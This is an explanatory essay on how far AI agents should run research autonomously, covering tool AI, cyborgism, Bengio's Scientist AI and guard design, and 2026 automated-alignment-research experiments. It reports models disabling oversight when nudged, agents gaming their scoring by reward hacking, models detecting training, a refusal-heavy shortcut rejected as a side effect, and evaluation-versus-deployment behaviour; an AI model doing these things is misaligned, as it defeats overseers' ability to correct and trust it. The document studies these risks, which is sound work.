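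Opponents fear that agents could escape this kind of control without anyone intending it. Mitchell and colleagues argue that guardrails cover only what people anticipated, while an agent that writes code can keep creating processes outside them. Adewumi and colleagues cite experiments by Meinke and colleagues in which leading models tried to disable oversight after researchers strongly nudged them to pursue a goal. Because of the nudging, the experiments are poor evidence of how often models would do this in ordinary use, but they show that models sometimes will.

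An agent could do excellent research and still resist correction, and a more capable agent would be harder to stop, so better performance alone wouldn't remove the objection to full autonomy. The objection would largely disappear only if agents also reliably accepted correction and people had good reason to believe they did. Even then, someone could hijack an obedient agent and use it to do great harm.

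*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) acknowledges that people can't approve every action an agent takes on a long task, and recommends relaxing approval requirements as the agent demonstrates reliability. This approach works better for frequent, minor failures than for rare, severe ones. If an agent completes n independent tasks without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Three hundred clean runs are therefore consistent with a failure rate of 1%, and ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 takes about 30,000. The calculation also assumes that future tasks resemble past ones. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) warns of agents that behave safely during evaluation but pursue other aims in deployment, in which case a clean record would be little evidence of safety.

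Weighing harms against benefits is a weaker reply here than it was for ordinary errors, because nobody knows how likely people are to permanently lose the ability to correct powerful systems, or can put a limit on the harm if they do. Bengio argues in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that with such high stakes, people should want very strong evidence before concluding that there is nothing to worry about. He favours AI that helps with research without acting on its own. His argument puts the burden of proof on developers, but he doesn't say how much evidence would be enough, and a strict enough standard would rule out almost any new technology.

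Some critics say the debate is about an extreme that few people propose. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) answer Mitchell and colleagues on this point in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*. They support agents that act for users online, but only within a scope the user has delegated, with verified credentials and a duty to serve the user's interests. They accept that serious dangers remain even with these limits.

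How well this reply works depends on what "full" means. Adewumi and colleagues use the term only for AI that can develop its own objectives without responsible human oversight, and few developers say they want that. Unsupervised work within limits is much more popular. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) reports that some developers advocate making maximum use of agents' autonomy, with many agents working in parallel, and that running them in isolated containers makes this less risky. A ban on full autonomy would therefore not cover most research agents, but the reply doesn't address the worry that their limits might fail. Companies also plan to go beyond their present products. In *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race*, Perrigo (2026) describes AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic warning of the dangers of self-improving AI while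 working to build it.

Another reply is that, because of that race, a company that holds back may fall behind. If the most careful developer gives up autonomous research while its rivals continue, the world faces nearly the same risk and the careful developer has less influence over it. This is a serious objection to one company abstaining on its own, but it doesn't show that autonomy is safe. Because every competitor can make the same argument, it is also a reason to agree on common limits. It doesn't justify removing every check either, since a company can let agents run for days and still require approval before they change the systems that monitor them.

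### Who answers for what an agent does

Feng and colleagues note that responsibility becomes harder to trace as AI acts more independently. If an agent publishes a false result, the fault could lie with the researcher who set the task, the company that trained the model, the engineers who built the harness or the manager who decided nobody needed to check. The agent itself is a poor candidate for blame because, as Mitchell and colleagues observe, philosophers usually explain agency through beliefs, desires and reasons for acting, which today's AI systems are not known to have.

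Rules can partly settle who is responsible for an agent's actions. Pattison and colleagues treat an agent as a means for a person to exercise rights they already have, which suggests that whoever delegates to an agent should be responsible for the results. The Singapore Consensus recommends that when agents pass work to other agents, whoever operates the coordinating software should oversee the whole chain.

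It is easier to name a responsible person than to give that person a fair chance to prevent the harm. For example, a company could hold a researcher responsible for an agent's paper on whether a training method makes a model less deceptive, even if the researcher was only an observer and received the paper once it was finished. If the agent chose a flawed test and the researcher had one afternoon to review three weeks of work, the company has mostly found someone to blame. Clear rules answer the objection when the responsible person has the time and information to check the work, or when the company that chose the arrangement shares the liability.

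Reliable agents would fail less often, but people would still want to know who was responsible when one did, as they do after a rare aircraft crash. When a person makes a mistake, there is at least someone to question, retrain or dismiss, so the fact that human-run systems also fail does little to answer this concern.

### Decisions people may want to keep

The remaining reason is that people may value making certain decisions themselves, even if an agent would never make a mistake. Feng and colleagues give the example of learning a skill, where the point is to do the task oneself. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, add the practical concern that extended use of AI erodes the abilities people need to oversee it.

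Adewumi and colleagues respond to the claim that people are a bottleneck to progress by arguing that taking people out of the process makes them redundant and deprives them of a sense of value. They would keep human oversight even where full automation was possible and profitable, partly to give workers time to learn new skills.

This argument proves less than its proponents want. A researcher who stops launching training runs by hand loses very little of value, and a patient waiting for a treatment could reasonably prefer one that agents find this year to one that people find in ten years. Agents can also give people more control over their own lives. Pattison and colleagues expect agents to offer ordinary users help that mainly the wealthy now get from lawyers, brokers and personal assistants, such as challenging an unfair charge.

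The objection, then, mostly fails as an argument against delegating routine work. It is stronger for decisions about what to aim for, especially if the consequences fall on other people. Values partly determine whether a model counts as deceptive when it omits an awkward fact, and how much risk a company may impose on the public to get a result sooner. An agent could correctly predict what people would choose, but that does not replace asking them. Leaving such decisions to people also slows research very little, because they come up far less often than commands to run.

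### Burnham's call for human control

British Prime Minister Andy Burnham took up the issue of control before a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he called on countries to rally behind the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He plans to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an agreement, the "Manchester Compact", built on four guardrails:

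- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good ends, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The statement asks for humans to retain control, but it doesn't oppose autonomy as such. It sets no maximum level of autonomy and doesn't require a person to approve each action. An agent that worked alone for a week could meet the first guardrail, as long as someone could detect a problem and stop it in time. Burnham warns about AI that could build its successors without human control. Current AI is less advanced, according to the *Technical primer* published the same day by the AI Security Institute, the British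 government's AI testing body. AI systems already propose and test their own ideas in some projects, but people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

Even so, the first guardrail could be hard to meet. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems. A strict reading of the guardrail would keep a powerful agent under close supervision until its developers can show that they would notice it going wrong, while a loose reading might require only an off-switch. The institute plans to publish details of new international standards for discussion, which could narrow the gap between these readings.

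Burnham also asks which humans should have control, and says that elected governments serving the public must shape AI's future. A company whose staff could stop any of its agents at any moment would meet Mitchell and colleagues' demand for human control, but people outside the company might have no say in what the agents were building. The guardrails on disclosure and independent checks address that problem, and they would matter just as much if the agents always followed instructions.

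## Could AI speed up research without acting on its own?

Some researchers want AI to supply ideas, explanations and predictions while people decide what to do with them. This idea is older than today's language models. If the approach worked well enough, science could gain some of the speed expected from agents while people kept control.

### Tool AI

In 2012, the charity evaluator GiveWell declined to recommend the Singularity Institute, a group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-executive director, objected in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) that the institute assumed such AI would be an agent. His counterexample was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, but the driver decides whether to take it.

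Karnofsky split the work of AI software into two steps. Tools and agents both first calculate which action would score best on some measure, based on the available data. In the second step, a tool explains the result to a person, while an agent carries out the action. Programmers can usually separate the two steps, so he expected that even very advanced AI could run as a tool, and that this would be much safer.

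Research needs new data, however, and collecting data is an action. Karnofsky answered that a tool could treat its existing data as fixed and tell people what else would be worth collecting, and why. Once people had seen that a particular kind of data collection worked as intended, they could stop reviewing it. This gives the tool some autonomy, but only for tasks where it has a good record.

The essayist Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which was online by 2017, that agents would beat tools economically and intellectually. The economic argument uses Amdahl's law. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, no improvement to the software can make the system more than twice as fast. Branwen also cites "advanced chess", in which people play with a computer's help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the software to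 catch blunders. Later, players left most of the game to the software and picked among its suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes, including misplaced mouse clicks, decided more and more games. Human judgement improved the play for some years and then made it worse, and the same could happen in research, though perhaps more slowly, because the result of an experiment is often less clear than that of a chess game.

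Branwen's second argument is that agents learn better because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose a scientist wants to know the temperature at which a material melts, to within a thousandth of the possible range. Testing random temperatures takes on the order of 1,000 measurements, while testing the midpoint of the remaining range each time takes about 10. Branwen cites a theoretical result that shows the same pattern.

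But a program that only recommends the next temperature, and leaves a person to set the oven, also needs about 10 measurements. The saving comes from choosing temperatures well, which software can do without controlling the oven. Having a person carry out each step adds a delay, which hardly matters if a step takes a day but makes the work impractical if there are millions of very short steps. For example, the Go-playing program AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, then became superhuman by playing against itself, and nobody could have approved every move. Those games took place in a simulation, so they support autonomy in closed environments more than autonomy in general.

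Branwen was largely right about the economics. Companies have put language models into loops with tools. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book on AI risk, attributes this to business sense and demand from users. Karnofsky was right that proposing an action can be separated from carrying it out, since the model proposes a command and the harness runs it. Unfortunately, this also makes it easy to turn a tool into an agent, because a short program can run the commands.

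The argument about learning has a more mixed record. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, acquired a wide range of abilities by predicting a fixed collection of text, without choosing any of it. This weakens the claim that tools would be much less intelligent than agents. But Branwen also began to take more seriously the risk that a tool's internal planning could turn dangerous, which he had thought mostly theoretical until GPT-3 proved good at imitating agents.

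*Tools want to become agents* describes another way the distinction between tools and agents could break down. If someone asks an AI tool for the best plan to reach a goal, the plan should use that person's resources well, and the AI itself may be the most capable of them. The best plan for finishing a research project might therefore be to let the AI run it. The researcher can refuse, but refusing will be harder if a rival has accepted a similar plan.

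With tool AI, people also have to do work that agents take over, such as setting up and running experiments. The four kinds of human input (specifying, steering, approving and checking) don't include this work, because they apply when the AI carries it out. If that work takes five hours of an eight-hour task, a tool that made everything else instant would give a leverage of only 1.6 (eight hours divided by five).

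### Cyborgism

In *Cyborgism* (2023), Nicholas Kees and a researcher who writes as janus proposed a closer partnership, in which people would speed up alignment research by continuously steering a language model. The model would extend their thinking and never pursue a goal on their behalf. Kees and janus preferred base models, which are trained only to predict text, not to follow instructions or please users. A base model can continue the start of a document in many different ways.

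Their main example of a suitable tool is Loom, an interface that displays these continuations as branches of a tree. A researcher might start with a paragraph about why a test for deception could fail, generate several continuations, delete the ones that go off topic and extend a promising one. The researcher can go back to any earlier point and try a different branch. With practice, users also learn what kinds of openings produce useful continuations.

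Kees and janus had three main reasons for working this way. First, base models made poor assistants because they lost track of long documents, strayed from the question and had a weak grasp of present facts. Second, correcting these faults would supply the missing parts of a dangerous autonomous agent. Third, Kees and janus expected dangerous agents to arrive soon after agents became really useful for research, leaving little time to benefit.

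Their second reason was that some of the faults are advantages when a person is in charge. A public chatbot has to avoid bad answers, but a researcher looking for an idea cares mostly about the best answer. If one continuation in 20 contains a useful idea, someone who reads 20 has a 64% chance of finding at least one. A model that gives nearly the same sensible answer each time would help less.

The third reason concerns control. An agent's preferences can influence a line of thought at many points, and people can't easily see those preferences inside a neural network. Kees and janus argue that a base model has no overall preferences coordinating its output, so only the person directs the line of thought.

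Steering therefore takes up nearly all the time spent on the four kinds of human input. The researcher specifies a starting point, checks ideas while choosing among them, and has few separate actions to approve because the model only generates text. This limits how much faster the research can go. If steering reduces an eight-hour task to three hours, the leverage is 2.7, and running a hundred more copies of the model wouldn't raise it because the researcher can't read any faster. Kees and janus acknowledge that human input holds back work that could otherwise run in parallel. They hope instead for kinds of thinking that people couldn't do before. Hours saved would not measure the value of an idea that nobody would otherwise have had.

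They describe much of the evidence for the method as anecdotal and include janus's account of using GPT-3 for hours a day. *The Compleat Cybornaut* reports that people at two training programmes, AI Safety Camp and SERI MATS, were studying the approach in 2023. LessWrong's index page on the subject, *Cyborgism*, lists a later interface, Pantheon, by Kees and Sofia Vanhanen. This is evidence of interest in the method, but it doesn't show how much research time it saves.

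The first reason is also somewhat weaker now. Other developers supplied many of the missing parts anyway, as OpenAI's research intern shows. A group that avoids agents therefore gives up more, and delays their development less, than it would have in 2023.

Cyborgism may be hard to sustain even among people who support it. Kees and janus compare the problem to designing a missile. Better fins and a better launcher make it more accurate up to a point, after which the easiest improvement is to let it steer itself. Researchers would likewise be tempted to record how they steer a model and train another model to do it for them.

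### Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors propose building a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without trying to change it, instead of relying on people to steer existing models (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*). They say that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and affordances (ways to act on the world). Scientist AI would keep the intelligence but have no goals and be able to do little except answer questions.

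Its first component, the world model, generates theories of cause and effect that could explain a set of observations. It gives more weight to theories that predict the observations well and to shorter theories. Each extra bit needed to describe a theory halves its starting weight.

The system would treat most text as evidence, too. If someone claims in a paper that a training method makes models honest, the system would record that the claim was made and treat whether the method works as a separate unknown. A language model trained only to predict text learns what people would write, which may be quite different from what is true.

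The second component, the inference machine, receives a question and a possible answer and estimates the probability that the answer is correct. It averages over the competing theories instead of picking a favourite. Suppose a model passes a test for deception after a new kind of training. The world model gives a 60% weight to the theory that the training worked and 40% to the theory that the model recognised the test. A researcher asks how likely the model is to lie in a new test disguised as ordinary work. If the first theory implies a 10% chance and the second a 70% chance, the answer is

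0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.34

The researcher can use the same numbers to choose an experiment. A lie in the disguised test would raise the weight on the second theory from 40% to about 82% (0.28/0.34), and a truthful answer would raise the weight on the first from 60% to about 82% (0.54/0.66). The researcher would learn nothing from repeating the original test if both theories predict that the model will pass again. Since nobody can list every possible experiment, Bengio and colleagues would train a generator to suggest the more informative ones more often. People would run or simulate the experiments and add the results to the data.

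Several parts of the design are meant to keep goals from developing. Training uses a fixed set of data and never rewards an answer for its effects on the world. The system keeps no memory between questions. Each question should have a single correct probability, which leaves no room to choose an answer for its influence. To avoid self-fulfilling predictions, such as an election forecast that changes how people vote, users can ask what would happen if nobody ever saw the answer.

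Bengio and colleagues would also use Scientist AI as a guard on agents. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action breaks at least one plausible interpretation of a safety rule, and block the action if that probability is above a set limit. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes deploying a software patch. Surrounding software would compare the predicted consequences with the limits before allowing the deployment.

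The alternatives leave people with quite different work.

| Alternative | Specifying | Steering | Approving | Checking | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool AI | Each question | Follow-up questions | Every action | Answers before use | People |
| Cyborgism | A starting text | Constant | Little | Mostly while steering | People |
| Scientist AI in research | Questions and data | Little within a question | Every experiment | Explanations and results | People |
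| Scientist AI as a guard | The agent's task and the acceptable risk | Depends on the agent | Cases the guard refers to people | The agent's results | The agent |

When people run the experiments, Scientist AI would save time mainly by helping them choose better experiments, so that they need fewer. If 70 of the earlier project's 100 human hours go on running experiments, halving the number of experiments would save 35 hours and speed up the whole project by a factor of about 1.5. Delegating those 70 hours to agents at a leverage of 10 gave a factor of 2.7. Halving the number of experiments would also halve the computing power needed for them, which matters a great deal if computing power is the tighter limit.

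There is good evidence that AI can speed up parts of science without being an agent. Bengio and colleagues cite protein folding, where software predicts a molecule's shape and scientists decide what to do with it. This example supports narrow prediction more than a general Scientist AI. They acknowledged in 2025 that researchers had tried the methods for generating theories only in particular fields, on theories short enough for fairly small neural networks, and had not yet shown that the methods would scale.

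### LawZero's work since the proposal

Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. In July 2026 it released a formal argument for the safety of the part of Scientist AI that makes predictions. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, prove an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one whose probability of causing a given harmful event, even behind a guard, is above a set threshold:

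chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with a similar training error, before training favours any of them. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

Those numbers are only illustrative. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a major disaster would require many false answers that fit together, and that C is small because training never rewards a predictor for bringing about an outcome. The theorem's reassurance depends on both assumptions. It also doesn't cover honest mistakes, misuse, or inputs designed to mislead the system. The paper states what preparing the training data must achieve, but doesn't give a finished algorithm for doing so. LawZero's announcement, *An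 AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes the framework as a fundamental shift in developing safe AI, which seems premature while so much depends on untested assumptions.

LawZero has also tested existing language models. According to LawZero's *Research*, Damiano Fornasiere and colleagues altered the internal activity of models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families while they processed one sentence, then asked the models which sentence was affected. The models identified it easily, often with perfect accuracy. One of the alterations, switching off some of the activity at random, is a common training technique, so a model might be able to tell when it is in training. If so, good behaviour during training would be weaker evidence of good behaviour afterwards. The finding strengthens the case for a predictor with nothing to gain from behaving differently after training,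 but it doesn't test whether LawZero's design would produce one.

### A predictor in a loop

The research cycle of Scientist AI resembles the agent loop. The system proposes an experiment, someone runs it and adds the result to the data, and the system proposes another. A person may have to do the physical work in a chemistry laboratory, but experiments on AI models are programs, so a script could launch them. If one did, the whole system would be using tools over many steps to pursue a goal (reducing uncertainty), which would make it an agent even if the predictor inside it has no goals.

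Bengio and colleagues foresaw this problem in their 2025 proposal. They describe a user who repeatedly asks what an agent would do to reach some goal, acts on each answer and feeds back the result. Those answers could include subgoals that are useful for almost any purpose, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. A system that looks for informative experiments could also find ways to tamper with the source of its information.

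The simplest reply is to have a person review each proposed experiment before it is run, but this gives up much of the speed. Another is to have a second copy of Scientist AI check each proposal. Bengio and colleagues say the checker must be at least as capable as the system it checks. They would also word questions so that the imagined world excludes the AI's own computer, so a plan to alter its code would not count as an experiment.

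The 2026 paper offers a better reply. It accepts that the system may need some agency, but puts that agency in ordinary code around the predictor, where people can read and audit it. This is an advantage over today's agents, in which training may have produced goals that nobody wrote down. But a readable instruction can still have harmful results. Whether "Run the most informative experiment" is harmless, for example, depends on which experiments the predictor suggests and which ones the guard blocks. The paper's proof doesn't cover agents built in this way.

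The objection therefore defeats the claim that an automated Scientist AI would not be an agent. It could still be a safer agent, which may be enough to justify building it. Its speed would then come from autonomy and depend partly on how cautious people made the guard. If the system proposed 10,000 actions a week and the guard referred 1% of them to a person, reviewing them at three minutes each would take five hours. If a stricter guard referred 10%, the review would take 50 hours, more than one person's working week.

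## What happened when agents were given research problems and left to work alone?

In several experiments in 2026, researchers gave agents a problem and let them work on it for hours or days without directing each step. The agents did best when a program could score every attempt. They did worse on social-science papers, which a reader has to judge, and on an industrial search problem where finding the best solutions required changing approach.

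### A weak teacher and a strong student

People may one day have to train AI models that are smarter than they are, using judgements that are sometimes wrong. Wen and colleagues gave their agents a small version of this problem. A weak model, standing in for the people, picks the better of two chatbot replies, sometimes wrongly. A stronger model then trains on those labels. The stronger model can end up better than the weak one if the training method brings out what it learned in earlier training and doesn't just copy the weak model's mistakes. The agents had to find such a method.

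Their score was the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy the stronger model reaches when it trains on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that reaches 70% has a PGR of 0.5, and one that does no better than its teacher has a PGR of 0.

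Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then took over. Each had its own sandbox, working code for the known methods and access to a server that scored its predictions, and they shared findings on a forum. They reached 0.97 within five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. With the made-up accuracies above, the student would be right 79.4% of the time instead of 64.6%.

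Some of the agents' methods were simple. One trained the student on the half of the examples where the teacher was most confident, then on all the examples in smaller steps, and reached 0.68. Wen and colleagues say they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have spent coming up with the solutions themselves.

The human score is a weak baseline, however. Two people had a week to get the best results they could from four existing methods, while the agents could invent new methods and had many more working hours. The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Seeing a score after every attempt, they would have fitted their method partly to that particular test, so 0.97 probably overstates how good the method is.

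### How much direction the agents needed

Wen and colleagues gave each of the nine agents a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, or giving some training examples more weight than others. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that a second team of nine, which had no suggestions and explored fewer ideas, still reached almost triple the human score, or a little under 0.69. Nine short prompts take very little human time to write, and they may account for most of the difference between that score and the first team's 0.97. Some of the difference could also be luck, because there was only one team of each kind.

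In Wen and colleagues' development runs, prescribed workflows gave worse results because they led agents to start full training runs even when an idea rested on an untested assumption. Agents left to themselves ran a small experiment to test the assumption first. Giving agents specific ideas that Claude had written in advance also worked badly, partly because many of the ideas sounded sensible but failed. Wen and colleagues did not repeat these runs at full scale.

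These results support giving agents a broad direction and then leaving them alone, at least when the agents can measure their progress with a reliable score.

### Whether the methods worked elsewhere

Some agents cheated by exploiting accidental patterns in the data and weaknesses in the scoring, which raised their scores without solving the problem. Researchers call this reward hacking. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they closed one loophole, the agents found others. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries.

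A better test of the remaining methods is whether they work on data the agents never practised on. Wen and colleagues took two methods the agents had developed on chatbot replies and used them to judge maths answers and pieces of code. They let themselves adjust the settings but not the methods.

| Method | PGR on maths | PGR on code |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second | 0.75 | Below 0 |

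The best method scored about twice as high on code as the human baseline. The second method relied on the stronger model's own first guesses, which were much worse for code, and it left the student performing worse than its teacher.

The researchers also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, one of Anthropic's commercial models, using the company's own training system. The gain of half a point was within the noise. According to the technical report, this method had reached a PGR of 0.78, so the result is little evidence about the one that reached 0.97. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* and Anthropic's summary both call the method tested the best one. Wen and colleagues suspect that they elicited the commercial model's preferences too crudely. They also acknowledge that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models they were developed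 on.

### Ten alignment failures

A second Anthropic experiment tested agents on a wider range of problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open models. Five agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a method and wrote a short paper describing it. A second AI model checked the code against the rules. The agent then had about 30 minutes on one AI chip to train the model, and a separate program scored the result.

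A method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. If a model starts at 0.5 on a benchmark and training raises it to 0.8, the method has closed 60% of the gap. Each behaviour had three to five benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues combined the scores with a geometric mean so that an agent couldn't do well by improving only one. A method that closes 81% of the gap on one benchmark and 1% on another gets 9%, whereas an ordinary average would give it 41%.

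For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the behaviours. The table shows the best result from Chen and colleagues' agents and how long the agents took to beat the best human idea.

| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed by agents | Human ideas | Hours to pass the best one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% | 5 | 0.0 |
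| Deception | Says things it knows are false when pressured | 82% | 6 | 9.7 |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79% | 3 | 2.8 |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% | 7 | 14.5 |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group drive what it writes | 60% | 4 | 6.7 |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information where it shouldn't | 57% | 0 | – |
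| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for a needless advantage | 41% | 1 | 3.5 |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% | 0 | – |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% | 0 | – |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | 4 | 7.4 |

The improvements carried over to other tests. For all ten behaviours, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains persisted on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also tested the models with Petri, in which one AI model invents situations meant to provoke bad behaviour and another scores the conversation from 1 (safest) to 10. The trained models did better on almost every behaviour.

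The size of the improvement varied a good deal. In one set of Petri conversations, the best method for prompt injection lowered the score from 8.7 to 2.1, 86% of the way to the safest score. The best method for deception lowered it only from 7.5 to 5.7, or 28% of the way, although it had closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks. A method from the middle of the deception rankings did just as well in these conversations, so the agents' later gains on deception may have been mostly limited to the benchmarks.

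The choice of benchmarks mattered even more. When Chen and colleagues scored a team on a single prompt-injection benchmark, its winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks it closed 2% and −12%, so it made the model worse on the second. The agents had optimized for the score they were given, and the researchers' decision to use several benchmarks led to a broader improvement.

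In a separate experiment, twelve agents spent a week reducing ten kinds of harmful behaviour in a larger model. Their highest-scoring version got 48 points, but it also refused harmless requests more often. The researchers had expected this shortcut and built in a check for side effects that rejected it. The best version that passed every check got 22 points.

The main experiment's check on general ability was looser. It rejected a method only if the model clearly got worse at general knowledge, maths or following instructions. For all ten behaviours, the chosen method lowered the score for following instructions, by around ten points in half the cases. The methods still passed because a drop of up to roughly 11 to 13 points could be noise. Chen and colleagues wrote in the first version of the paper, released in August, that the methods preserved general capability, but later changed this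 to "largely" preserving it.

In a test closer to commercial use, agents running Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, their best attempt had closed 65% of the gap in a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. This is more encouraging than the half-point gain on Claude Sonnet 4, but the agents had been trying to improve the score on that same audit, and it covered only ten kinds of behaviour.

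### Whether people and agents had the same chance

The human researchers had far less time and computing power than the agents, and they couldn't run experiments. Each had up to eight hours to write a proposal in a web form. Chen and colleagues then implemented it and trained the model three times, but the researcher had no chance to see the results and try again.

| | One human idea | The agents' work on one failure |
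|---|---|---|
| Working time | Up to 8 hours | Up to 240 hours, across five agents |
| Methods tested | 1 | About 150 |
| Chip time for training | About 1.5 hours | About 75 hours |
| Feedback | None | A score after each attempt |
| Cost of the work, without chips | Up to $1,200 | Up to about $960 |

The costs in the last row are based on the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid people and the roughly $4 an hour in model fees for each agent. The agents had 30 times as many working hours as a person had for one idea, but cost slightly less. At the same hourly rate, two people working eight hours a day for seven days would cost $16,800, close to the $18,000 cost of the agents in the weak-teacher experiment. The agents therefore compare better with people on results per dollar than on results per hour.

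Testing about 150 methods also inflates the best score. If 150 equally good methods each had a typical measurement error of three points, the highest score would be about eight points too high. That is too little to explain the result on jailbreaks, where the agents closed 67% of the gap and the best valid human idea closed 10%. It could explain more of the difference on sycophancy, where the figures were 26% and 12%.

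According to Anthropic's summary, agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and people closed 20%. The agents' figure is the average of the best methods from several runs, but the human figure is the average of all six proposals. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

The best human idea and the best agent method for reducing deception also shared a basic approach. Both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure that it gives without pressure, using its own honest replies as examples, though the agents' version had further refinements. This suggests that much of the agents' advantage came from being able to experiment, which people could also have done with more time. Chen and colleagues see the result as support for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods and people refine them. They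 don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

### Starting from a human idea

Chen and colleagues also tested whether experienced researchers could help by giving agents a starting point. In 30 runs the agents began with one of the researchers' proposals, and in another 30 they chose their own direction. Both groups did about equally well. Giving each of the five agents a different human idea didn't help either. The agents explored more widely at first, but that advantage disappeared within about 20 methods.

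The agents still relied heavily on human ideas. All of them read published research before starting, and for sycophancy, 98% of their methods used a technique that human researchers had published in 2023. The experiment shows that one more proposal adds little when agents can already draw on years of published research. The result could be quite different in new fields without such a literature.

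In the weak-teacher experiment, by contrast, different starting directions helped a lot. This may be because those directions were vague, since specific ideas made the results worse there too. Claude Opus 4.8 may also be better than its predecessor at finding a good direction by itself, or the newer problems may have had more obvious solutions. Neither experiment distinguishes between these explanations.

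Both experiments used problems with an automatic score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that on alignment problems that lack such a score, agents could produce convincing research with systematic errors that nobody notices.

### Social-science papers with and without human decisions

An economics paper has no single score for an agent to raise. A program can confirm that a calculation ran correctly, but someone has to judge whether the data can answer the question and whether the conclusion follows. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested how much human decisions improve such papers.

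In one experiment, copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose a question about a dataset, designed a study, analysed the data and wrote the paper. In one version, each stage led automatically to the next. In the other, a person approved the question, the study design and the decision to publish. Each version ran 100 times, on three modern health datasets and a Chinese population register from the Qing dynasty. Three experts, who didn't know which version had produced a paper, looked for critical flaws such as invented references or conclusions that the results didn't support.

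They found such flaws in 72% of the runs without human decisions and 16% of the runs with them. The difference was largest for the Qing register (88% versus 16%), which rarely appears in published research and was probably the least familiar to the model.

Human decisions were only part of the reason for the improvement. The version that included them also used fixed, tested code to prepare the data and calculate the results, while the other version let the model write its own. Zhu and colleagues did another 80 runs on two of the datasets to separate the effects of the two changes. The table gives the share of runs with a critical flaw.

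| | With human decisions | Without human decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 20% | 35% |
| Code written by the model | 45% | 70% |

Fixed code alone cut the failure rate from 70% to 35%, a larger drop than human decisions alone achieved. Adding human decisions to the fixed code cut it to 20%. But each group had only 20 runs, so the second drop was from seven failures to four, which could easily be chance.

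Zhu and colleagues also counted failures in a way that favours human decisions. They counted a run as a success if the person refused to publish a flawed paper, because the system had contained the error. In one such case, the model tried to measure how a rural health-insurance scheme affected inflammation by comparing rural and urban residents. The two groups were already diverging before the scheme began, so the comparison couldn't isolate its effect. Early drafts understated this problem, and the person eventually refused to publish.

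Stopping that paper was useful, but it didn't produce a good one, and a person who rejected everything would have a failure rate of zero. The experts judged that the study design could support a claim about cause and effect in 65% of runs with human decisions, compared with 31% without. This is a large improvement, but smaller than the fall from 72% to 16% suggests.

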